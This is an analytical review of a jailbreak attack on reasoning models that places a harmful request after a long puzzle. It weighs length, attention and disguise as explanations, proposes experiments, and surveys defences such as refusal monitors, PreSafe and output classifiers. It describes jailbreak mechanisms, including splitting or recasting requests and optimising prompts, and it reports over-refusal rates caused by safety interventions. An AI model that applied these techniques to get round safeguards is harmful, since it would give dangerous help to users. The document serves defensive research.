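attention rate = attention on the request during the attack ÷ attention on it before the attack

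This resembles the attention ratio but, unlike that ratio, can fall because of crowding. In the invented example, the request's attention at 4,000 reasoning tokens is 0.34 times its attention at 1,000, while the attention ratio stays at 0.10.

Their main test used an attack that gradually optimises a string of characters placed after the request. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. The string's length stayed the same, so crowding can explain at most the initial loss. The later fall must come from the string's content, which makes this better evidence for a selective shift than the 17% drop in Qwen3-14B.

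Two other kinds of jailbreak have no clear path from failure to success, so Hu and colleagues took finished attack prompts and replaced random parts of the added text with a placeholder. As they left more of the attack intact, attention on the request fell and the success rate rose. They call this pattern universal, but they tested only three attacks on four models of similar size. None of the models wrote a reasoning trace, and they measured attention at the first token of the answer, so the study does not show what thousands of tokens of harmless reasoning would do.

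A falling attention rate could also be a side effect rather than the cause of compliance. Text that persuades a model to comply may attract attention because it is persuasive, leaving less for the request. To change attention directly, the team divided the prompt's attention scores by a number below one before converting them into weights. This widens the gaps between scores, so the tokens that already had the most attention get more.

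The change cut the average success rate of a set of jailbreak prompts from 100% to 51%, with rates between 28% and 75% depending on the model. The quality of ordinary answers fell slightly. An evaluator preferred the models' answers to those of a reference model 81% of the time, down from 83%.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether restoring attention to the harmful request in a jailbreak restores refusal, but the intervention does not control which tokens receive more attention. Hu and colleagues point out that it could work in two ways. If attention concentrates on the harmful request, the model may recognise the harm and refuse. If attention concentrates on the surrounding text, the model may lose track of the request and give an answer that does not fulfil it. Both outcomes count as failed attacks, but only the first supports the idea that attention to the request restores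 refusal. Counting refusals separately from off-target answers would distinguish them.

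## Is the cause length or disguise?

Refusal dilution assumes that the model would recognise the harmful request and refuse it if the puzzle were shorter. That may not be true of this attack. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the attack also recasts the request in the puzzle's terms, so the model may not recognise it as harmful.

If disguise explains why the attack works, the attack resembles older jailbreaks more than its name suggests. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier methods that rewrite a request so it looks benign, for example through role play or a cipher. The long reasoning trace would then be a by-product, and the high success rates would be poor evidence that reasoning weakens refusal.

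### Five possible causes

Three other features of the attack could raise its success rate. It repeatedly revises its prompts against the target model, so part of its success may come from this search. The puzzle sets a task, and a model trained to complete tasks may continue through to the harmful request at the end. The prompt ends with a cue for a final answer, which may lead the model to answer when it would otherwise have assessed the request first.

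The table shows how a high success rate should change if one cause is mainly responsible for it. Each column changes only one thing about the attack.

| Main cause | Short puzzle | Request left plain | One attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reasoning trace | Falls sharply | Stays high | Stays high |
| Recasting of the request | Stays high | Falls sharply | Falls if a good disguise takes several tries |
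| Repeated optimisation | Stays high | Stays high if the attacker can still revise the puzzle | Falls sharply |
| Pull of finishing the task | Stays high | Falls if the request no longer seems part of the task | Stays high |
| Final-answer cue | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high |

None of these changes would expose the cue, so researchers would have to remove it in a separate test. Recasting and the pull of the task are also hard to separate, because putting a request in the puzzle's terms makes it part of the task. Researchers could separate them by keeping the request openly harmful but presenting it as a required step. If the model still complied, disguise could not be the reason.

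If the success rate fell under the one-attempt rule, that result would need a follow-up too. The search might succeed by finding better wording or by luck, since a model that usually refuses sometimes complies. To tell which, researchers could send each finished prompt once more in a new conversation. Prompts that had worked by luck would mostly fail the second time, while better-worded ones would mostly work again.

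### What the existing results can separate

The attack succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-5-mini at minimal reasoning effort. If that setting kept the reasoning traces short, this is evidence that the attack does not need long reasoning. The disguise, the search, the task and the cue could all still have worked as usual.

In Qwen3-14B's activations, however, the refusal component fell as the puzzle trace grew, even though none of the harmful requests was reworded in the puzzle's terms. That kind of disguise therefore cannot explain the fall. The result is evidence that length has some effect on the refusal signal, though not necessarily on compliance.

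The headline success rates do not separate the effect of length from that of disguise. Every attack in that experiment could use a long puzzle, a recast request, a cue and repeated revision, and a 94% success rate is compatible with almost any relative contribution from each. Inspecting the finished prompts would not settle the question, because the method calls for long puzzles and all the prompts therefore contain them, whether or not short ones would have worked.

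*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (March 2026), a defence paper, comes closer to varying both length and disguise. An appendix describes tests of DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes, with their reasoning limited to 1,024 tokens, then fewer, down to single digits and finally zero. The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, where most are plain, and WildJailbreak, where many have a misleading framing.

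On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate fell almost steadily as the reasoning limit shrank. On WildJailbreak, it was higher overall, stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32, and dropped sharply only when reasoning was nearly or completely off. WildJailbreak's misleading requests thus needed very little reasoning to succeed, which fits the disguise explanation. The results for StrongREJECT's plain requests are closer to what the length explanation predicts.

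This comparison is a limited test of the puzzle attack. The two collections contain different requests, so they differ in more than framing. The models were reasoning about the request rather than a puzzle, and 1,024 tokens is far shorter than a 47,000-token trace. The trend on plain requests may not generalize, since refusal rates in other models stayed nearly flat in the budget-forcing tests described earlier.

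### Refusing a request that the model has to infer

The disguise explanation requires that models often comply with a harmful request when they have to work out what it is. The February 2026 study *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested this by giving 15 models 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, each in four forms. One form contained the request word for word, and the other three split it into two, three or four incomplete pieces that the model had to combine. The final question was always the same neutral one.

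The researchers presented each form alone, and then inside 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of text from old books. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the response fulfilled the harmful aim, counted as unsafe. The safety ratio is the share of responses that scored below 5.

| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
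| Two pieces to combine | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three pieces in a chain | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four pieces with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Splitting the request lowered the average safety ratio by 44 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 48) with no added text. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by about 5 points for requests stated outright and 14 for split ones, and nearly all of that decline came in the first 16,000 tokens. Having to infer the request therefore mattered much more than length, and length had a larger effect when the model had to infer it.

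The gap does not depend on a long reasoning trace. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, which answer without one, had a safety ratio of 100% on requests stated outright with no added text. The ratio was 24% for GPT-4.1 and 33% for GPT-4o-mini on the split requests.

The models differed widely around these averages. GPT-OSS-120B stayed almost perfectly safe on outright requests at 64,000 tokens, but its safety ratio on split requests fell from 91% to 40%. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 55% even on outright requests, so added text alone can weaken some models. Qwen3-Next-80B became safer on split requests as the context grew, rising from about 44% to 60%.

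Extra text could lower the ratio just by moving the pieces apart, so the team also tested longer texts with the pieces kept side by side. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio still fell from 92% in 1,000 tokens of text to 79% in 16,000, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 79% to 70%. Length therefore has some effect even when the distance between the pieces stays the same.

The models could generally combine the pieces. When the researchers split harmless aims in the same way, GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed them correctly at least 95% of the time at every length. With harmful aims in 64,000 tokens of text, its safety ratio was between 40% and 53%. A simple failure to find the pieces probably doesn't explain that ratio, though these results don't prove that the model fully worked out each harmful aim.

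The reasoning traces suggest what went wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B on split requests in 16,000 tokens of text, the researchers sorted the failures by type:

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Did not identify the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, most failures were failures to identify harm, which is what disguise should produce. Disguise is a weaker explanation for the responses that complied but included a warning, since the model had presumably noticed something wrong. Those responses fit better with a tendency to finish the task. More effort reduced both kinds of failure, but failures to identify harm fell much more.

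This also suggests how length and disguise could work together. If a puzzle uses up the reasoning the model needs to recognize a disguised request as harmful, length would matter a lot for disguised requests but very little for plain ones.

The study is only indirect evidence about the puzzle attack, because the user supplied the long text and the models did not have to reason about most of it. The size of the 44-point gap is also uncertain, because the pieces contained technical detail that the outright request lacked. A model could produce a harmful answer partly by repeating that detail. A fairer comparison would include the same detail with the outright request.

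The disguise was also imperfect, because in 161 of the 300 sets of pieces, a second model found at least one piece that hinted at harm. These hints would tend to reduce the measured effect of disguise, while the extra detail would tend to increase it. The gap was also smaller on HarmBench, the collection that Zhao and colleagues used. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B's safety ratio there was 91% for outright requests and about 69% for split ones.

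### Checking whether the model recognises the harm

Measurements inside the model could show whether a recast request escapes recognition. As described earlier, activations at the last token of a request mainly reflect whether it is harmful. To place a new request, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared its activation h with two averages:

score = similarity(h, average refused harmful request) − similarity(h, average accepted harmless request)

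Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two activations. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score means the activation is closer to those of harmful requests.

Researchers could calculate this score at the end of the request in a puzzle prompt, once with the request stated plainly and once with it recast. If the plain version scored positive and the recast version negative, the disguise would have kept the model from representing the request as harmful. If both scored positive and the model still complied, the model would have represented the request as harmful despite the disguise, and something else must have weakened refusal.

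The reasoning trace comes after the request, so it cannot affect the score. A low score would therefore suggest that the prompt is the cause, however long the trace is.

The test would need some calibration. Zhao, Huang and colleagues note that the two groups may overlap, so zero may not be the right dividing line, and they tested only small chat models. The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions seems fairly general. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions differ in certain layers, and reports the same structure in five model families. It also calculated both directions at tokens in the model's response. If the method carries over to reasoning models, researchers could track refusal and recognition of harm separately through a long reasoning trace.

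### The crossed experiment

No published test has varied the length of the puzzle reasoning and the wording of the request independently. Researchers could do this by giving one model the same harmful requests in four conditions, combining short or long reasoning with plain or recast wording. The invented success rates below show how the results would differ under each of the main explanations.

| Explanation | Short, plain | Long, plain | Short, recast | Long, recast |
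|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Disguise alone | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Each adds separately | 5% | 45% | 50% | 90% |
| The attack needs both | 5% | 10% | 15% | 90% |

The last column, which is the condition closest to the published attack, is the same in every row, so the published success rates cannot show which explanation is right. The two middle conditions are the most informative. A high success rate for long reasoning with a plain request would support refusal dilution, and a high rate for short reasoning with a recast request would support disguise.

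If both middle rates were low, the two factors would depend on each other. Researchers can measure this dependence as:

interaction = (long recast − short recast) − (long plain − short plain)

In the invented figures, the interaction is 0 when each factor adds separately and 70 points when the attack needs both.

The puzzles should take up about the same space in the prompt but differ in how much reasoning they require. Researchers would also have to count the tokens in each reasoning trace, since a puzzle meant to be easy may still produce a long one. The final-answer cue should be the same in every prompt.

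Every condition also needs the same number of attempts. The cleanest version would use prompts written in advance and send each one once. A second version could allow, for example, ten revisions per request, with the same feedback in every condition, to show how much revising the prompts helps the attack. In the plain conditions, those revisions could change only the puzzle, because otherwise the attacker might gradually disguise the request.

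Recasting a request can remove its harmful intent, as rewriting often did in OpenAI's test. A harmless answer to the softened request would then look like evidence that disguise weakens refusal. To catch such cases, human raters who do not know which condition produced each response could check whether it gives the help that the original request sought.

One hundred requests per condition would be enough to detect large effects. With success rates near 50% and independent samples, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points for a difference between two conditions and 20 for the interaction. Using all 400 text-only requests in HarmBench would halve both margins. The four conditions would use the same requests, so a paired analysis could probably narrow the margins further.

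## What each explanation implies for defence

The right defence against the puzzle attack depends on why the attack works. Zhao and colleagues propose monitoring refusal activations across the model's layers, penalising dilution of those activations, and keeping the model's attention on the harmful part of the prompt however long it reasons. Nolan wrote in Fortune that early tests of such a defence had restored safety while the model still answered normal questions well, but the paper reports no tests of any of these proposals.

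All three proposals assume that the model recognises the request as harmful and then loses that recognition. If the attack disguises the request, the model may never recognise the harm, which would leave these defences with nothing to protect.

### If the refusal signal fades

A monitor could track the refusal component while the model reasons and raise an alarm if the reading is high at the end of the prompt but low when the answer begins. A low reading alone is not enough, because harmless requests also give low readings. A temporary dip in the middle of the trace should not count either, since the Princeton team found one in ordinary traces too.

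In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an activation pattern that may serve as an early warning, since it often persists even when a jailbreak has suppressed the final refusal signal. Their detector, SALO, looks for this pattern in a selected range of layers, and it improved detection of several families of jailbreak in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. A similar detector might help against the puzzle attack if the pattern also appears when a puzzle comes before the request.

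No single monitoring signal seems to work for every attack. *TERM* (2026) compared six on three chat models, using 650 jailbreak prompts and 550 harmless ones for each. In two of the models, a measure of how widely attention is spread caught many prompts from three kinds of jailbreak early, with false alarms capped at 5%. A different signal rose quickly for requests written in cipher. The attention measure covered only the most recent 128 tokens, so it would need a much wider window to include a request followed by thousands of tokens of reasoning.

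Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack and the monitor catches every attack. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so only about 2% of the alarms would be real. A developer could not refuse every flagged request, but could send them to a slower, more accurate check. Monitoring activations also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model does not have.

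The text of the trace is easier to monitor. *SFCoT* (2026) proposes checking and correcting reasoning steps as the model writes them. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* describes SafeThink, which uses a separate safety model to score the trace and inserts a short reminder to think safely when the score is too low. In tests on six open models that handle images and text, SafeThink cut one model's attack success rate from 63.3% to 5.7%, and accuracy on a maths benchmark barely changed. Correcting the first one to three steps was usually enough. In the puzzle attack, however, those steps may contain only the puzzle, leaving nothing unsafe to correct until the model turns to the request.

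The other response to a fading signal is to train the model to refuse harmful requests that follow long harmless traces, or to add a penalty during training whenever the refusal component falls. With the penalty, the model could learn to keep the component high without refusing. Training directly on refusals avoids this but takes a lot of computation. With 5,000 harmful examples and 47,000 tokens of reasoning in each, the traces alone would come to 235 million tokens. The training set would also need harmless requests after equally long puzzles, or the model might learn to refuse whatever follows a puzzle.

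A cheaper option is to have the model decide before it starts to reason. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* describes a method for this called PreSafe. The team recorded which requests a safe model refused, for example a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, and trained a small classifier to predict those refusals. They then trained the reasoning model to match the classifier's predictions using only its activations on the prompt:

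total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × error in predicting refusal

The constant λ sets how much the safety decision counts. The ordinary training teaches the model to reason about harmless requests and to refuse harmful ones immediately. After training, the model runs without the classifier.

Across six open reasoning models, PreSafe reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, from 44–69% to below 4%. It reduced the rate for a collection of handwritten jailbreaks from 62–89% to at most 3%. The approach suits the puzzle attack if the reasoning trace is what weakens refusal. It would help less if the model cannot tell that the request is harmful until it has reasoned about it.

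### If attention moves away from the request

A developer could counteract lost attention by raising the request's attention scores. Adding a constant b to those scores multiplies the request's weight relative to the other tokens by e^b. In the invented example from the discussion of attention, extending the trace from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens cut the request's share from 3.2% to 1.1%. Setting b to ln 3, or about 1.1, would restore the share to about 3.2%. With a 47,000-token trace, b would need to be about 3.5.

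It is hard to know which tokens should get more attention. "Enforcing attention to harmful spans", as Zhao and colleagues put it, requires a system that can find the harmful span, and a system that could do so reliably could simply refuse. Increasing attention to the user's whole message avoids this problem but also increases attention to the puzzle. More attention to the request might not restore refusal anyway, since the model must also attend to those tokens to write a harmful answer.

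A simpler defence is to have the model reread the request before it answers. The software would insert a copy of the request after the trace, perhaps with a question about whether to answer it. This adds few tokens and needs no access to activations. But rereading could make answers less accurate, as repeating an instruction did in the maths experiments described earlier. The software would also again have to separate the request from the puzzle or repeat both. If the request is disguised, the copy would be disguised too.

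### If the request is disguised

If the puzzles work by disguising the harmful request, the most direct defence is a separate classifier that checks the finished answer before the user sees it, however long the reasoning was. A harmful answer may be easier to recognise than the request. The classifier would also help if the cause were a fading signal or lost attention, because it does not depend on the attacked model's own refusal.

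The attack's published success rates are some evidence that checking finished answers for harm could work, because each success is a response that a judge labelled harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 99 of 100 requests when it was the target, and the same model, acting as judge, labelled those 99 responses harmful. It could apparently detect harm in finished answers to requests it had failed to refuse.

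But the judge had an easier task than a filter would have. Under the JailbreakBench standard, the judge compares the response with the original harmful request, whereas a filter in a commercial product would have only the disguised prompt and the answer. The success rates also don't measure how often the judge would flag harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges can do badly on the borderline responses that jailbreaks tend to produce.

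Tests of other attacks suggest that disguising a request makes classifiers less reliable too. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, adding one safety classifier reduced one attack's single-try success rate to zero, from 83% in one test setting and 93% in another. The same classifier was less effective against ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it inside another task. ReNeLLM's success rate fell from 60% to 25% in one setting and from 63% to 37% in the other.

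An output classifier also adds expense and delay, because a second model has to run on every answer. Many products display text as the model writes it, but a full check has to wait until the answer is finished, and in this attack the harmful part comes at the end. If users can see the reasoning trace, the classifier has to check that as well. The developer of an open model cannot make anyone run the classifier.

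### What existing interventions do to harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would resist the puzzle attack perfectly, so a useful test of any defence also counts refusals of harmless requests. Ri and colleagues, the Princeton team that found that refusal is largely predictable before reasoning starts, ran this kind of test on nine existing safety interventions. They did not use the puzzle attack, but several of the interventions resemble the defences above.

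Three of the nine add safety text to the trace while the model is running. SafePath puts a short safety message at the start, PSR makes the model stop periodically to reflect, and SafeRemind inserts reminders where the model seems about to settle on a decision. The other six involve further training, such as fine-tuning on examples of careful safety reasoning. One of them, RAPO, rewards the model for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk of the request.

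In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts it refused. Lower is better for both.

| Model | No intervention | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath | RAPO (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 34.7 / 35.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 17.7 / 49.9 |
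| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 55.4 / 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 44.0 / 67.5 |

Refusals of harmless prompts rose in 32 of the 36 combinations of nine interventions and four models. No combination lowered both these refusals and compliance with harmful prompts. Some interventions made the models less safe. STAR-1, which trains on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, cut GPT-OSS-20B's refusals of harmless prompts from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised the model's compliance with harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%.

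The reminders had their worst effect on Phi-4-Reasoning. Without an intervention, it refused 53% of harmful prompts and 39% of harmless ones. With SafePath, it refused 68% of harmful prompts and 72% of harmless ones, so it became slightly more likely to refuse the harmless ones. Qwen3-8B did better with ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safety reasoning. Its refusals rose from 13% to 69% on harmful prompts and from 6% to 45% on harmless ones. The gap between the two rates grew from 7 points to 24, which may mean that the model became better at telling the prompts apart. But the gap may also have grown because the model became more cautious in general, since a model that refuses almost nothing cannot have a large gap.

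These rates probably overstate the problem for everyday use. GPT-OSS-20B refused 45% of the harmless prompts with no intervention, so many of them must have looked suspicious. The rates are still a reason for concern about the puzzle attack, where a defence has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when both follow a long puzzle.

The inference-time interventions also failed to make the models deliberate more. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, SafeRemind reduced the average number of switches between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance from 1.43 per trace to 0.30. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026), which introduced SafeRemind, claims that the method improves safety without harming reasoning ability. Both results can be right, because a model can stay good at maths while refusing more harmless requests.

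No published work appears to test a defence against the puzzle attack itself. Defence papers from 2026 generally use older or different attacks. PreSafe's evaluation cites the puzzle attack but uses PAIR, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG, which optimises a string of characters added to the request. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training safer reasoning, also uses GCG and PAIR, and a related attack, TAP.

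### Disclosure and the developers' response

Before publishing, Zhao and colleagues reported the attack to developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, shared logs, code and prompts with them, and offered to help. They write that all the developers acknowledged the report and that several were "actively evaluating mitigations", but they do not say which ones or describe any mitigation. One member of the team, Mrinank Sharma, worked at Anthropic, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the research with funding or credits for using their models.

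None of the four developers seems to have responded publicly, so the only account of their replies comes from the researchers. Outsiders cannot tell whether any company changed its models or filters because of the report.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where senior author Fazl Barez works, used the finding to argue for better ways to report such flaws. It warned that public bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, can spread knowledge of a vulnerability, and that private reporting channels often have no formal process. It called on AI companies to set up secure reporting channels, such as private bug bounties.
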